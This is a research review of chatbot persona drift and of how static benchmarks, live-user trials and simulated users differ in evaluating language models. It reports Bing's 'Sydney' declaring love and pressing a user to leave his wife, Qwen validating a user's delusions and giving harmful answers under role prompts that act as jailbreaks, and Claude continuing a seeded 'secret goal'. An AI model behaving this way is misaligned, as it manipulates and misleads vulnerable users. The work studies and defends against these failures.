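A few months later, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, offered a more general account of such conversations, and cited Roose's. They begin with what a language model computes, which is the probability of each possible next word (or piece of a word) given all the text so far:

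*P*(*w*ₙ₊₁ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ)

A developer makes a chatbot from a language model by putting a hidden introduction at the start of the text. It typically describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue, like the opening of a play. The user's message comes next, and the model continues the script. The most likely continuation is whatever the assistant in the script would say, so the model in effect plays that character.

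The hidden introduction is short, and each new message and reply adds to its description of the character and can override it. Users can therefore lead a chatbot, deliberately or not, into a role its designers never intended. These roles come from the model's training text and include rejected lovers and machines that turn on their makers. On this account, when Roose asked what Bing secretly wanted, he turned the script into one about an AI with secret wants. Bing's answer became part of that script, and its later replies had to fit it.

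Shanahan and colleagues argue that no real self was hiding behind the assistant. They compare it to a chatbot playing twenty questions, which has supposedly thought of an object. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, which shows that it had never settled on one. Bing's shadow self might likewise have been only one of several that fit the conversation. Someone could test this by regenerating Bing's reply many times to see whether it described the same desires. Consistent replies would not prove that a hidden self existed, though, since a model may also keep returning to a well-known story.

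The account does not easily explain conversations in which nobody asked for a character. The Washington Post described one in *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* but could not verify it. In that conversation, Bing insisted that the year was still 2022 and that the film *Avatar 2* was not out yet. When the user disagreed, it wrote, "You have been a bad user. I have been a good Bing." The blogger Simon Willison quotes more of the exchange, including Bing's suggestion that a virus might be making the user's phone show the wrong date.

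The account explains why a chatbot's character can change, but it does not predict which character will appear or how much pressure it takes to produce one. A defender can say that the user had started a quarrel and the model continued it, as people often do. That is plausible, but a defender could say something similar about almost any response from the model.

### Whether training fixes the character

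A stronger objection is that Shanahan and colleagues were describing *base models*, which have not had the further training that makes them assistants. Companies do much more of this training now than in 2023, so a few messages may no longer be enough to change the assistant's character. Shanahan and colleagues said it was unclear how far their account applied after such training.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a version of the account for trained assistants, in which a model learns to simulate many characters from the text it is first trained on, and further training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines its traits. In this version, the model is still playing a character, but the Assistant is now its strong default.

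Marks and colleagues give an example that resembles a small version of the Sydney conversation. They asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants and started its private reasoning for it with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". These words implied that Claude had a secret goal, and it supplied a familiar one, "making paperclips", from a famous thought experiment about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that Claude's training had given it this goal.

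This shows that a trained assistant can still continue such a part, but it doesn't show how easily a user can get it to, because Marks and colleagues wrote the opening into Claude's reasoning. Roose could only ask Bing questions, which it might have declined to answer.

### A direction for the assistant character

To find out how firmly training holds the character in place, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. The list can be treated as a position in a space with many dimensions. Lu and colleagues looked for a direction in that space that tracks how much the model is behaving as the assistant:

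1. They chose 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and jester, and wrote five instructions for playing each one.
2. They had the models answer 240 questions under each instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role, and used another model to discard answers that did not fit the role.
3. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one position per role. They did the same for the model's normal answers as an assistant.
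4. They subtracted the average position of the roles from the position of the assistant. The result is a direction that they call the *Assistant Axis*.

In all three models, the roles differed mainly along a direction close to this one. Evaluators and consultants were near the assistant's end, and ghosts and bards were far from it.

Lu and colleagues then changed the activations to check that the direction affects behaviour. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally said it was Qwen. When they pushed the activations away from the assistant's end, it said it was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. When they pushed further, it talked of praying to "the god of the code".

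### Which messages move a model

*Persona drift* occurs when a model moves away from its trained assistant character during a conversation. Lu and colleagues measured it in conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models playing the users. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects for every pairing of model and simulated user.

All three models stayed close to the assistant's end when they helped with coding or writing. They moved well away from it when users discussed emotional problems as they would in therapy, or when users asked about AI self-awareness. Lu and colleagues also grouped the individual messages by the position of the reply that followed:

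| Replies stayed near the assistant | Replies moved away from it |
|---|---|
| Requests for a limited task, such as a checklist | Pressure to reflect on its own nature ("You're still hedging") |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe what its experience is like |
| Requests to edit a text | Requests to write in a particular voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Disclosures of emotional vulnerability |

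Roose's questions about the shadow self belong in the right-hand column and his question about the rake in the left. No one in these conversations was trying to break the model's rules. For example, the user who mentions that their hands shook at a pottery class is only confiding in it.

The content of the latest message predicted between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on its previous position. This favours Microsoft's explanation about tone over its explanation about length.

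However, a message about grief, for example, usually follows other messages about grief, so the analysis cannot fully separate the effect of the latest message from that of the earlier conversation. Sending the same message after different conversations would separate the two effects better.

A conversation about insider trading shows both effects. The user first told Qwen to play a broker of illegal information, and its replies began far from the assistant's end. Ordinary questions about how to research investments gradually brought it back. Qwen had consistently given unethical information until then, but when the user next asked how to get a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated runs. Roose asked only one practical question before Bing started talking about love again.

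Drifting away from the assistant character does not always make a model harmful. Qwen gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, though both roles are about equally far from the assistant. Across many roles, there was a moderate correlation between how far a reply was from the assistant character and how harmful the next answer was. Harmful answers very rarely followed replies that were close to it. Leaving the assistant character seems to make harmful behaviour possible, and whether it happens seems to depend on the new character.

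### Limiting the movement

Lu and colleagues also tried to keep models near the assistant's end, with a method they call *activation capping*. At each chosen layer, it applies this rule:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the model's activations, *v* is the Assistant Axis (scaled to length 1), ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along the axis, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. If the model is above *τ*, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below *τ*, the rule moves it to *τ* without changing its activations in any other direction. Lu and colleagues set *τ* at about the assistant's average position.

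In tests on Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful replies to 1,100 prompts that used a role to get harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent. It did not lower the models' overall performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence. Without capping, such prompts had worked between 65 and 89 per cent of the time across the three models, so many would still succeed with it.

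Capping also changed conversations that resembled Roose's. In one, a user kept telling Qwen that it was more than pattern matching ("I can feel it") and said family members were worried. Qwen eventually replied, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real". When Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and did not endorse the user's theories.

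The results support parts of both positions. Training gives these models a default character, and ordinary work rarely changes it. But Lu and colleagues describe the models as only "loosely" tethered to it, and the models moved furthest from it in conversations about feelings and their own nature, as Roose's was. None of the three was a leading model even when the study appeared, and the simulated users may have pressed harder or more steadily than people do.

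*Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests how a character can return after an interruption. It later re-ran one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, in which Qwen takes on a persona called Aura, and applied capping only while Qwen was writing. This kept Qwen's replies near the assistant's end of the axis but barely changed its position while it processed the user's messages. The persona therefore seems to be active only while the model writes, and something earlier in the conversation must bring it back for each reply. If Bing worked similarly, the earlier declarations of love could have revived Sydney after the advice about rakes. This comparison is speculative because the experiment used one conversation with a different model.

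### Later results on current models

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations, using a record of a real coding session with 1,242 user turns. They copied the session at 12 points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how much it sounded like a standard assistant.

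Seventeen of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real coding session than after filler. For example, a model might say it had no preferences after filler but choose Python after the coding session. The shift was often present at the first point measured rather than building up steadily, which is another reason to doubt that length alone causes drift.

This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps models in character, but they measured activations during the coding, while Ding and colleagues asked personal questions afterwards and judged the style of the answers. Claude had also written the assistant's side of the session, so the other models may have been continuing in Claude's voice. That would fit the role-play account, since a model that continues a transcript takes on the character already in it.

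The size of the shift depends heavily on which model judges it. When Ding and colleagues extended the test to 57 sessions, five judge models disagreed even on whether the average shift was towards or away from the standard assistant. They agreed more on how the models ranked by shift. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 shifted most, by 1.20 points, followed by Claude Fable 5.1, while GPT-6 hardly shifted, so newer models are not always more stable on this measure.

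A short reminder restored the standard style in nearly all the models. But the reminder included a statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, and several of the questions that followed were about its preferences, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Repeating other instructions worked about as well.

Choosing Python is also very different from urging a man to leave his wife. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues tested a current leading model in a conversation like Roose's, so their results cannot show how such a model would respond to an hour of questions about its hidden desires.

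### The same words from a sceptic

Roose asked Bing about its shadow self to find the limits of what it would say, as people who probe models often do, not because he believed it had one. In his column he wrote that he understood how such models work and that he had rolled his eyes when a Google engineer claimed one was sentient. He said he believed he was using a text predictor, but he addressed most of his messages to a character.

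A believer could have typed the same invitation, and Bing would have received the same text. The conversation therefore illustrates the second link, most clearly in the reply about the shadow self, which took up an idea Roose had just introduced. It is little evidence about the first link, because it cannot show whether believers are more likely than sceptics to send such messages. Believers and sceptics might also respond differently to Bing's replies. Roose answered the declaration of love by saying he was married, but someone who thought Sydney was real might have returned it.

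The conversation's effect on Roose's beliefs is easier to see. A week earlier, he had written that Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. After the conversation, he had trouble sleeping and thought the chatbot was not ready for human contact. He had considered factual errors the biggest problem with such models, but now worried more that they would learn to influence people. He still did not think that Sydney was sentient.

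## A model's score alone and its results with real users

Many of Roose's questions responded to something Bing had just written. Most tests of language models leave out this kind of exchange. In a *static test*, researchers send a model prompts written in advance and score its replies. In a *live-user test*, real people hold conversations with the model. A model can do very well in a static test and still give its users little help.

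### What a static test measures

MedQA, a widely used static test, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The score is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Because exam writers have already chosen which facts about the patient to include, the score measures how well the model answers complete, well-written questions.

Developers like such tests because they are cheap and repeatable. A developer can run thousands of questions after every change to a model and give competing models the same ones. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) adds that static tests come with answers a program can check, and that such answers are expensive to produce for conversations. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that testing with real users gives the most natural conversations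 but is harder to scale and reproduce.

### The medical advice trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial, led by the University of Oxford, that compared language models alone with people using those models on the same medical problems. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios based on conditions ranging from the common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate.

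The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. Participants imagined they had the symptoms, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Those with a chatbot had to consult it at least once and did not know which model it was. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

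The researchers also gave the full scenarios and the same two questions directly to the models, and searched the conversations for the conditions the models mentioned to participants.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in their answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
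| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, though that still implies that fewer than half of the control group's answers included one. The two groups did about equally well on the course of action. The trial therefore shows that these chatbots were no better than people's usual sources, and worse for identifying conditions, but not that they were worse than no help at all.

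The gap between the models alone and their users is also much larger in naming conditions than in choosing a course of action. Llama 3 chose the right course less than half the time even with the full scenario, and its lead over its users on this question could be due to chance. Part of the gap in naming conditions may come from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more would have had an advantage.

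### What went wrong in the conversations

Some of the right answers never came up in the conversation, and participants did not use many of those that did. To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario.

In 16 of the 30 conversations, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. Several participants mainly asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else.

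The models also made mistakes. Two first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. Two others focused on a single term that was not central to the case, in one instance "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended an incomplete American telephone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. In the most serious example, two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

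Participants often left a relevant condition out of their answer even when the model had mentioned it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Of the conditions participants named at the end, 38.7 per cent were correct. This is only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random, so participants seem to have had little ability to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

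Some users recovered from the models' mistakes by steering the conversation back to the problem. The sample is too small to show how common any of these patterns was, particularly those that appeared in only one or two transcripts.

### Beliefs about the chatbot and ordinary difficulty

The trial did not vary what participants believed about the chatbot, so it cannot measure how much their beliefs contributed to these failures. The transcripts and participants' explanations contain only a few signs of such beliefs. Two people seem to have relied on the chatbot as they would on a person, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another apparently held back information on purpose and later used it to check the model's suggestions.

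Ordinary difficulty in describing a medical problem could explain much more. People without medical training often don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors ask questions. The scenarios deliberately included irrelevant details, so participants had to choose what to mention. The control group also did poorly, which shows that the task was hard even for people who didn't have to explain anything to a chatbot.

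Beliefs may still have affected what people left out. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine might type "bad headache stiff neck", while someone who thinks of it as a doctor might describe the illness in full. But the customers in Zhang and Yu's study gave chatbots about as much useful information as they gave human agents, so there is reason to doubt that people routinely withhold facts from a machine. Researchers could test this for medical advice by describing the same chatbot to some people as a search tool and to others as a medical adviser, then counting how many of the important symptoms they mention.

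### The same task in one message or several

People also leave facts out of their first message because they expect to add them later. Laban and colleagues tested how this affects a model when it has every fact by the end. They took 600 tasks from existing static tests, in areas such as programming, arithmetic and summarising documents, and split each into small pieces. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the model is first asked only how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight. It gets the number he makes, the number he needs and the rate of melting in later messages.

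A simulated user, played by another language model, revealed at most one piece per turn. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times on each of 15 models in three forms:

- the original instruction in one message
- all the pieces in one message, as a list
- the pieces spread over several messages

The models kept 95.1 per cent of their original performance on average when they received all the pieces in a list, but only about 61 per cent when the pieces were spread over several messages. Splitting had therefore lost little information, and the models did worse because the information arrived gradually.

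To see whether the models had become less capable or less consistent, the researchers looked at how the ten scores for the same task varied. They defined a model's *aptitude* as its 90th-percentile score, which is roughly its performance on a good run. Its *unreliability* was the gap between good and bad runs:

*unreliability* = (90th-percentile score) − (10th-percentile score)

The models' aptitude fell by 16 per cent when the task was spread over several messages, and their unreliability more than doubled. They could often still solve a task, but their good and bad runs on the same task differed by about 50 points out of 100.

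Models tended to answer before they had all the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on their own mistaken answers. Another test suggests that these early answers still lowered scores after the model had all the facts. When the user restated every piece in a final message, GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 90.9 it scored when it received the same list at the start. The last message contained everything the model needed in both cases, so the earlier conversation probably caused the remaining gap.

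More turns do not always lower performance. When the researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini translate a document a few sentences at a time, the models did about as well as with the whole document, because they could translate each sentence largely on its own. Performance drops when a later message changes what the whole answer should be.

These results suggest that users' beliefs could matter more by affecting whether people give a task all at once or in pieces than by affecting how polite they are. An ordinary "please" changed accuracy by about two points at most in the experiments on tone, whereas spreading a task over several messages lowered scores by about 25 points. If people who see a chatbot as a conversational partner reveal a task bit by bit, and people who see it as a tool write out full instructions, they could get very different results. The opposite is equally possible, since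 people also type fragments into search engines. Laban and colleagues did not study users' beliefs, so any link between those beliefs and how people give instructions is a conjecture.

### Newer models

Laban's team later retested models from GPT-5 onward and found that the average drop had shrunk from 39 to 33 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The largest improvement was in Python programming, where some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent.

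In September 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, reported results for eight models on 414 of the same kind of tasks. Average accuracy was 91.7 per cent with the whole task in one message and 55.4 per cent with the task in pieces. Two of the newer commercial models show how much this depends on the task:

| Accuracy (%) | GPT-5.6 Luna, one message | GPT-5.6 Luna, in pieces | Claude Sonnet 5, one message | Claude Sonnet 5, in pieces |
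|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 96.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 | 88.0 |
| Arithmetic problems | 95.1 | 76.7 | 95.1 | 65.0 |
| Database queries | 94.4 | 43.0 | 94.4 | 42.1 |
| Commands to other software | 86.5 | 41.3 | 95.2 | 51.0 |

These two models now have almost no trouble with programming, perhaps because developers have trained them heavily for long coding sessions. The database results need more caution, because something in the test itself may be holding the scores down. Five of the eight models, from four developers, each answered 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks correctly when given them in pieces, compared with between 99 and 106 when given them in one message. Such different models would be unlikely to reach the same limit independently.

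Chen and colleagues also had the user suggest a change and then reject it. Average accuracy fell by a further eight points, even though the final request was the same. In one problem, the user proposed raising a worker's pay from $0.80 to $0.90 per task and then decided against it, but GPT-5.6 Luna still used $0.90 in its calculation. People often think aloud like this when they treat a chatbot as a conversation partner, and a static test would not detect the effect.

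Other studies from 2026 also found that the drop persists, but their estimates of its size differ. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated Laban and colleagues' six tasks with five models and found losses ranging from 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on complete instructions but not the smallest loss, so testing only with complete instructions would not have shown which model's score fell least in conversation. They also replayed conversations with the models' earlier replies blanked out, and found that those replies hurt later answers in some tasks and helped in others.

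Tack and colleagues made the simulated user reveal facts gradually, revise them and switch between related tasks. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 99.0 to 80.5 per cent on school arithmetic, but only from 86 to 80 per cent on 50 real programming problems, a difference of three problems. GPT-5.1 fell from 72 per cent to zero on the same programming problems, but this is weak evidence of how well it understood the user, because it tended to use up the actions the test allowed before it had finished.

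Some of the evidence uses questions from real people. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on patients' medical questions and follow-ups, and GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next. *ToolTurns* (2026) found a smaller decline for Claude Opus 4.8, from 74.7 per cent on opening requests to 68.6 per cent on the second follow-up. These figures include no comparison with the same questions asked in a single message, so the follow-ups may simply have been harder.

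The problem does not seem to be a fixed limit of language models. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small open models to answer gradually revealed tasks as they would answer complete ones. The models then reached 92 to 100 per cent of their single-message performance. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models keep the ability to solve the tasks but misjudge what the user wants. None of the results above comes from the most capable models available in December 2026, which may have closed more of the gap.

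### Humanlike behaviour after the first reply

Static tests can also miss social behaviour. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) looked for 14 behaviours that might lead people to see a chatbot as human, such as expressing empathy, claiming to have feelings or referring to a body. It tested four models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Each model had 960 five-turn conversations with a simulated user who sought friendship, life coaching, career advice or help with planning. Software counted words such as "I". For the other behaviours, three models, including the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decided by majority vote whether each reply contained them.

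For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the conversations with the behaviour first showed it after the opening reply. A test that stopped after one reply would have missed it in those conversations.

This does not show that the models became more humanlike as they went on. A conversation with five replies gives a behaviour four chances to appear after the opening one. Suppose each reply has the same probability *p* of containing it, regardless of what came before. Among the conversations where it appears at all, the share in which it appears in the opening reply is

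*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)⁵)

This is close to one fifth for a rare behaviour, and it stays below one half unless *p* is more than about 48 per cent. Only two of the behaviours, validating the user's feelings and using words such as "I", occurred in more than half of the replies from all four models. So the late first appearances are about what we would expect even if the conversation had no effect on the model.

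Ibrahim and colleagues have somewhat better evidence of such an effect. The models were more likely to give a humanlike reply after another humanlike reply than after one with no humanlike behaviours. However, the subject of the conversation could produce the same pattern, because the models were more humanlike throughout conversations about friendship or life coaching than in ones about careers or planning.

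The researchers then tested whether these behaviours affected real people. They randomly assigned 1,101 participants to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro instructed to show either many of the behaviours or few. On average, people rated the version showing many 4.0 out of 5 for human likeness, and the other 3.25. They also used more human terms when describing it in their own words. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence for the return link, from a model's behaviour to users' beliefs about it.

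The four models from 2024 behaved similarly, but current models may not. They differed widely when Ding and colleagues tested how a long coding session changes a model's manner.

### The case for static tests

The result of a live-user test depends not only on the model but also on who the users are, what they already know, how the chat window works and how the researchers explain the task. In the medical trial, for example, technical faults stopped some models from replying in time, and the researchers had to replace 98 participants. A patient at home would have faced such a fault too, but it is unrelated to a model's medical knowledge. If people do badly with a chatbot, its developer cannot tell from the result alone whether to change the model, the interface or the instructions to users.

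Live-user tests are also poor at ranking models. The medical trial had 600 responses per group, so a difference of less than about six percentage points between two groups could easily have been due to chance. A developer testing whether a new version is two points better would need many more people. The trial took nearly eight weeks to collect 2,400 responses and cost about £2,900 in participant payments, while Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations for about $5,000.

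In a static test, however, the person who wrote the questions takes the user's place and gives every relevant fact in a single clear message. The score therefore measures how well a model does for someone who writes like that. Bean and colleagues compared the models' results on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions with those of participants who used the models. In several cases, a model answered more than 80 per cent of the questions on a condition correctly, while fewer than 20 per cent of its users' answers were correct. MedQA scores were also largely unrelated to which scenarios users did well on, but some conditions had very few questions (tinnitus had only six), which could have made a real relationship hard to see.

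The two kinds of test are most informative together. Only the participants' results showed Bean and colleagues that there was a problem. Without the models' scores on the full scenarios, they might have concluded that the models lacked medical knowledge, when in fact the right answers were getting lost in the conversations. They recommend testing with real users before anyone offers such a chatbot to patients, which is reasonable because a health service needs to know what happens to its patients, whatever the cause.

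A result from live users can also become outdated when the users change, even if the model stays the same. Participants in the medical trial used the chatbots in autumn 2024. Šekrst and Karlić found that people stated what they wanted from ChatGPT less often in 2025 than in 2023. If patients have changed in the same way, they might now tell the same three models even less about their symptoms. The models' scores on the full scenarios would not change.

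## Simulated users and replayed conversations

Tests with live users are slow and expensive, so researchers often use simulated users or replay real people's messages instead. Simulated users can react to the AI's replies, though perhaps not as a person would, while the people who wrote the replayed messages are no longer there to react.

### How simulated users write

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations held by 146 people with 1,856 held by simulated users. Both groups asked a chatbot to help them plan a trip, a meal, a gift or a way to learn a skill.

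| | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which the user was polite | 99.8% | 4.7% |
| Conversations with only positive feedback | 99.6% | 25.1% |
| Conversations in which the user promised to follow the advice | 95.6% | 13.6% |
| Average length of a user's message, in tokens | 178 | 37 |

People were rarely rude. GPT-4o classified the conversations and labelled 95 per cent of the human ones neutral. Its standard for politeness seems to have been stricter than the one Alavi and colleagues used to count polite messages. The two groups talked to partly different chatbots, and people received much longer replies, but these differences can hardly explain a 95-point gap.

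Wang and colleagues suggest that people may see the chatbot as a tool and care more about clarity than courtesy, but they did not ask participants how they saw it. They also interpret a promise to follow advice as a sign that the user treats the chatbot as an authority. By that measure, simulated users write like unusually deferential people, probably because developers trained the underlying models to be agreeable assistants.

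### Easier users and higher scores

Agreeable users can make a chatbot look better than it is. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the place of the simulated customer in τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent changes flights or handles returns. The agent completed 63.6 per cent of the tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers.

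A person might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", while a simulated customer would give a full name, email address, order number and date at once. About 29 per cent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's. Laban and colleagues found that models do much worse when they get the facts gradually, so giving everything at the start could by itself make the tasks easier. The simulated customers also complained less when the agent made mistakes.

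Researchers cannot correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then gave 18 of the tasks to real people. The agent succeeded with only 39.0 per cent of participants in the United States on tasks it had completed in 60 per cent of its simulated runs, and with 30.8 per cent on tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer.

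The second result may come partly from how Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks. They picked some because the agent had failed all five simulated runs, so any change could only be an improvement. That does not explain the fall from 60 to 39 per cent. The simulated results were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, missing the real success rate by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English.

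Simulation has worked better for testing AI interviewers. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) compared the results of simulated interviews with those of 15 studies involving 450 people. Across 12 measures, the average correlation between simulated and real results was 0.86. A high correlation means that simulation can show which interviewers do better, but the scores themselves may still be wrong. An interviewer also asks most of the questions, so the simulated person has fewer decisions to get wrong.

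### Models trained to write as users do

Most simulated users are assistant models prompted to act like a customer or a patient. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model, UserLM-8b, on about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations to predict the user's messages rather than the assistant's. They gave it only a general aim for each conversation, and it generated the wording. On coding and mathematics tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6 per cent when an ordinary assistant model played the user and 57.4 per cent when UserLM-8b did.

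A simulated user that garbles the task will also lower the score, so the lower score is not necessarily more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues tried UserLM-8b as a customer, it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. It seems to have had trouble following the detailed instructions each customer received. They rated it 62.0 out of 100 for overall similarity to people, below GPT-4o at 71.2. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

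Training may work better when the conversations resemble those in the test. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) reports that small models trained on real customers' conversations performed well, while GPT-4o mini with written instructions scored very low for realism.

It is hard to say what a realistic simulated user should look like. In a blind test in *PersonaForge* (2026), annotators judged 72 per cent of simulated conversations to be human, but only 75 per cent of real ones. An automated judge in *ToolTurns* gave simulated users higher marks than the reference dialogues (0.851 against 0.772), partly because it rewarded long and cooperative conversations. *VERA-MH* (2026), which concerns mental health chatbots, points out that clinicians may compare simulated conversations with talk therapy, although people usually write to chatbots much more directly.

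### How simulated users react to replies

A simulated user can sound like a person but react differently to what the chatbot writes, which matters for the return link. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) uses real conversations in which ChatGPT had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and compares the user's actual next message with one written by language models.

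| Next messages that pushed back | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |

Real users objected more often when ChatGPT disagreed with them than when it agreed. GPT-6 Luna, playing those users, objected equally often in both cases because it responded mainly to whether ChatGPT was right. When ChatGPT had endorsed a claim that a judge model considered false, Luna pushed back 58.1 per cent of the time, compared with 12.2 per cent for real users. In one case, a user had argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole. ChatGPT agreed that an outside observer never sees an object cross the horizon. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

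The size of the gap between Luna and real users depends on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, Luna often wrote something like "I meant ...", which Huang's main analysis did not count. In a small sample of these messages, about half were a way of insisting. Counting half of all such messages as pushback would shrink the gap from 12 points to about 5. Claude Opus 5.5 responded to disagreement much as real users did, but pushed back far more often overall than they did.

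A simulated user that corrects its own mistaken beliefs is a poor substitute for a person a chatbot might mislead. In a test for delusional conversations, it could stop the delusion from escalating because it knows more than a real user would, making the chatbot look safer than it is.

*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found another sign that simulated users respond too little to the AI. The study compared 2,000 simulated conversations, including job negotiations with an AI hiring manager, with a parallel study of 290 people. In the simulations, the user's personality and the AI's characteristics had comparable influence. With real people, the AI's characteristics mattered much more, especially whether it revealed some of its reasoning.

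This difference may come partly from the study design. Cohen and colleagues gave half of the simulated users low agreeableness, but only 25 of the 290 people scored low on it, which made its effect harder to detect in the human study. Still, a language model instructed to have a certain personality can be expected to act it out, and it may do the same with a belief.

### Giving a simulated user a belief about the AI

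These studies did not vary what the simulated user believed the AI was. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues came closer in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), where they gave each simulated user one of 13 characteristics, including trust in AI, little knowledge of AI, and attachment anxiety (a worry that others will not stay close). They then counted the messages that treated the assistant as having a mind, such as "What do you think?"

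Attachment anxiety raised the share of such messages by an average of 13.4 percentage points. Trust in AI had no reliable effect. Both little and extensive experience with AI raised the share slightly, which suggests that simply mentioning AI in the instructions had an effect. The results also depended heavily on which model played the user. Attachment anxiety raised the share by 24.0 points with Claude Haiku 5.5 and by 1.6 points with GPT-6.1 Sol.

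Yan and colleagues did not tell any simulated user that the assistant had a mind, because they wanted to see when users would write as if it did. They also did not score how well the assistants helped. No published study seems to have told different simulated users that the same assistant is a tool, a person, an authority or a character, and then compared the assistant's scores, so it is unknown how much these beliefs would change them.

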